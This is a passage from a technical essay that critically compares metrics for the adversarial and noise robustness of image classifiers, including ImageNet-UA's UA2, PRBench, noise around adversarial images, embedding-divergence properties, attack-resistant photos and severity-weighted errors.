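The score, UA2, is a network's average accuracy under the eight attacks. To check that the attacked photos were still recognisable, the team asked people to label them. People correctly labelled 91.2% of the attacked photos and 95.4% of the unaltered ones. Glitch was the exception, with 80.2% of its photos labelled correctly. The best network's UA2 was 27.7%.

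| Network | Unaltered photos | PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, standard | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 adversarial training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
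| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Models rank differently by UA2 and by ℓ∞ robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-V2-L has zero robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, yet its UA2 is higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Among adversarially trained networks, however, Kaufmann and colleagues found that UA2 and ℓp robustness correlate.

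I would not put much weight on DINOv2's first place. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the ℓ∞ budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, and such a small drop is a known sign of gradient masking. Two versions of Auto-PGD together reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. The eight ImageNet-UA attacks also search with PGD, so they may be missing errors in the same way. The team reports Auto-PGD results only for ℓ∞ changes.

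Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend ℓ2 adversarial training over ℓ∞ training, because it gave the ResNet-50 a higher UA2. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in a paper of the same title, which describes an earlier version of the benchmark. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks at six strengths each. A network scores 100 on an attack if it withstands the attack as well as the best networks trained on it. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Accuracy on unaltered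 photos also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, which probably explains part of the drop in the average score. The best ℓ2-trained network averaged 50.7.

An average over attacks also does not measure how well a network does when the attacker can choose among them. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B has a UA2 of 22.3%, but it can classify at most 2.5% of photos correctly under all eight attacks, because that is its accuracy under Kaleidoscope. *Position* (2024) describes another benchmark that reports both average and worst-case performance, over nine attacks at 20 strengths. ImageNet-UA uses only three strengths to save computation.

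### Random changes instead of the worst one

Each ImageNet-UA attack can also run with random settings to test average-case robustness. With these settings, the standard ResNet-50 moves from last place to first.

| ResNet-50 training | Unaltered photos | Random settings | Optimised settings (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

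Much of the standard network's lead under random settings comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered photos. Dividing the random-settings column by the unaltered column shows that the standard network keeps about 73% of its accuracy, while the two adversarially trained networks keep about 77% and 74%.

The same question affects work on probabilistic robustness, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines as robustness to most changes instead of all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models on seven datasets, of which the closest to full ImageNet has 50 of its classes. For an image x with label y, their basic quantity is the probability that the network is right after a random change of size up to γ:

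$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

One score is the probability that an image keeps its label under a random perturbation, averaged over the test images. Another counts the images for which this probability is at least 1 − ρ. For example, an image with a probability of 98% is counted at ρ = 0.05 but not at ρ = 0.01.

The next table gives the average score for three CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s under uniform noise.

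| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target it separately. But their noise scores leave out images that the network misclassified without noise. They rightly reason that keeping a wrong label is no achievement, but counting those images as failures would also give no credit for it. The standard network would then be right about 92.6% of the time under noise up to 0.03, and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. At 0.12 the adversarially trained network does better by either method, with 79.5%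 against 44.6%.

Average-case scores reveal less about the worst case as images get larger. In the linear case that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, with d weights all of size m, the attacker shifts the score by εmd. If each pixel value moves by ε in a random direction instead, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is εm√d:

$$\frac{\text{worst-case shift}}{\text{typical random shift}}=\frac{\varepsilon m d}{\varepsilon m\sqrt d}=\sqrt d .$$

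The ratio is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 photo. Real networks are not linear and their weights differ in size, but the calculation shows why a network can be almost perfect under noise and have no robust accuracy. It also shows why choosing a tiny ρ doesn't turn a noise test into a worst-case test. On a photo, the random draw would have to land hundreds of standard deviations from its average to match the attacker, and no feasible number of samples would include one that did. (Randomised smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from noise only by replacing the classifier with a vote over noisy copies.)

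The average is the better measure when the concern is sensor noise or bad weather rather than an attack. It needs a stated noise distribution, though. At a nominal size of 0.08, the standard ResNet-18 scored 76% under uniform noise and 62% under Gaussian noise.

### Noise around an adversarial image

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used noise to test whether adversarial images are isolated points or belong to larger regions of error. Their classifiers were logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the deep network OverFeat on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images and added Gaussian noise 100 times to each one and to its original. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation.

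Moving all the adversarial images out of the wrong class required noise much stronger than the perturbation that had put them there, especially on ImageNet, so these images were not isolated. The original images were far more stable under noise than the adversarial ones.

Tabacof and Valle concluded from the two MNIST classifiers that a shallow classifier seems more robust than a deep one on the same task. Weak noise returned more adversarial images to the correct label for the shallow classifier than for the deep one. But strong noise also left more of the shallow classifier's images in the wrong class, which suggests the opposite.

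A flat decision boundary would probably produce both results. The attack stops just across the boundary, so weak noise sends about half the copies back, and strong noise still leaves about half of them across. The experiment therefore gives information about the shape of the region around an error, but little about how far the error is from the original image. The standard deviation of the adversarial changes' pixel values averaged 0.07 for the shallow classifier and 0.09 for the deep convolutional network. The shallow classifier also misclassified about 7.5% of unaltered digits, compared with 0.8% for the deep one. These results don't show that depth makes photo classifiers more fragile, because the ImageNet test didn't include a shallow classifier for comparison.

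### Formal properties of a metric

Few of these scores come with a statement of what a good score should satisfy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, wrote one down for a related problem. They studied six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine common changes, such as JPEG compression, fog and blur. These models output an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify the image, scaled to have length 1. A robustness score measures how much the embedding varies across the altered versions of an image, and higher values mean less robustness. Liu and colleagues ask for five properties:

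1. The score lies between 0 and 1.
2. Allowing more changes never makes the model look more robust.
3. The score is 0 if no allowed change moves the embedding.
4. The score is 1 if the embeddings of some set of altered versions add up to zero, which means they point in directions that cancel out.
5. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the score the same.

Scores based on cosine similarity or Euclidean distance between the two most different embeddings fail the fourth property. For example, three embeddings at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, but the lowest cosine between any two is −0.5, so the cosine score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 instead of 1. The Euclidean score is always the square root of the cosine score, here 0.87. Liu and colleagues' score, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which is 1 in this example. They prove that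 it has all five properties.

The failure matters little in practice, since Liu and colleagues say this worst case didn't occur in their tests. The second property is more useful because it also applies to scores for classifiers. Exact robust accuracy has this property, since a larger budget can't raise it, but UA2 doesn't. Adding a ninth attack under which DINOv2 kept 80% accuracy would raise its UA2 from 27.7% to 33.5%, even though the attacker would have one more option. Averages over random noise also rise when the added changes are mild.

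Even a score with all five properties can be a poor measure of the effect on classification, because an embedding may move a long way without changing the label, or cross a decision boundary after a small shift. Liu and colleagues found that average classification accuracy on altered photos was roughly a linear function of their scores, but this result was for common changes, not adversarial ones.

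An evaluator should state the type and size of the changes to the images, and whether they were chosen by a search or at random. The evaluator should also report the result for each attack alongside any average, as the JPEG attack's effect on the two ResNet-50s shows. For noise tests, the evaluator should also say what happens to images that the network gets wrong before noise is added.

### Photos that resist attack

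Some photos are much harder to attack than others. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) downloaded about a million photos from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class. Three standard networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) all classified 434,337 of them correctly. The team attacked these photos with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about two thirds of the usual budget, and kept the 15,554 that all three networks still classified correctly.

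The next table compares 5,000 of these photos with 5,000 random ImageNet photos. It gives each network's accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Random photos, budget 0.01 | Resistant photos, budget 0.01 | Resistant photos, budget 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 17.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.4% | 100% | 22.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 54.1% | 10.9% |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score near 100% because they were used to help select the photos. VGG-16 wasn't, so its 54.1% is better evidence that resistance depends partly on the photo. If a tenth of a test set came from this collection, a standard ResNet-50 would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 10% at this budget instead of zero.

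The survival rates are not fully consistent. About 3.6% of the correctly classified Flickr photos survived attacks on all three networks, but almost none of the random ImageNet photos survived an attack on ResNet-50 alone. Perhaps the Flickr photos are easier for the networks, or the two attacks were not equally strong. The collection is also uneven, with no photos for 396 of the 1,000 classes.

Pestana and colleagues propose three scores to reveal such bias in a dataset. The first is the share of images whose predicted label survives a given attack. The second is the smallest budget at which the attack changes the predicted label of a chosen share of the images. The third is the share of images that keep or regain the right label under a given defence. Each score depends on a reference network and an attack. The first score is a point on a robustness curve, and the second is the budget at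 which the curve has fallen to a chosen level, but here the network stays fixed and the images vary.

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a measure that needs no classifier. Object texture intensity is

$$\text{OTI}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j o_j\,|t_j| .$$

Here n is the number of pixel values, o_j is 1 inside the main object and 0 outside it, and t_j is the output of an edge filter. A separate program usually finds the object. If the object fills 40% of the photo and the average edge strength inside it is 0.2, the score is 0.08. If an object with the same texture fills 10% of the photo, the score is 0.02, and the measure predicts that the photo is easier to attack. Liang and colleagues report that the measure identifies vulnerable photos across many attacks and networks, including adversarially trained ones.

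Pestana and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about texture. They trained simple classifiers to recognise resistant photos, and found that photos with large brightness differences between neighbouring pixels were less likely to be resistant. Both findings could be right, because Pestana's texture measure covers the whole photo, including the background. A photo of a large, detailed animal against a plain sky could have little texture overall but a lot within the animal.

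Liang and colleagues' formula for attack success counts every photo that the network gets wrong after the attack, apparently including those it got wrong before. They note that small, weakly textured objects are difficult to classify, so part of the measured vulnerability may be ordinary error.

Many studies test only photos that every network in the comparison classifies correctly, as Rozsa's team did. This makes the comparison fair, but it selects easy photos. Selecting easy photos was also the first step in building the resistant collection. A robustness score should come with the rule for choosing images and a list of the images used. The accuracy of a familiar standard network on the same photos under the same attack would show whether the photos are unusually resistant.

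### Mistaking a husky for a wolf or for a truck

Robust accuracy counts all wrong labels equally. ImageNet has many dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so an attack that changes the predicted label from one breed to another counts as much as one that changes it from a dog to a truck. The accuracy metrics in the framework of Guo and colleagues do the same, although other metrics in the framework record how confident the network is in the wrong label.

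Whether an attack must reach a specific target class or just any wrong label matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where few of the ten classes are similar. On Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner needed a change three times as large to reach a typical target class as to reach any wrong label. The distance to the nearest error may therefore mostly reflect confusions between similar classes.

A metric could take severity into account by assigning a cost C to each pair of labels, for example from their distance in a tree of categories. The minimal distortion for an error of severity s or more would be

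$$d_s(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|:\ C(y,\hat y(x+\delta))\ge s\},$$

where ŷ is the predicted label. If every wrong label has a cost of at least s, this is the ordinary minimal distortion. Suppose one network mistakes a husky for a wolf at a distance of 0.2 and for a truck at 0.9, while another makes these errors at 0.3 and 0.4. The second is more robust by the usual measure, but the first is more robust against the serious mistake.

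Computing d_s takes more work because an attack has to target the classes that count as serious errors, and there could be hundreds of these per photo. An ordinary attack stops at the nearest error and may never reach them. AutoAttack targets nine high-scoring classes per photo, but these are likely to be similar to the correct class.

The penalties assigned to different errors are also open to dispute. Similarity between classes is a poor guide to harm in some applications, since two mushrooms can be neighbours in any tree of categories even though only one is safe to eat. A fixed table of penalties could also give a good score to a network that makes the errors its users care about most. Readers could apply their own penalties if the evaluator reported ordinary robust accuracy together with the wrong labels the attack produced, and said whether the attack looked for the nearest error or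 the most serious one.
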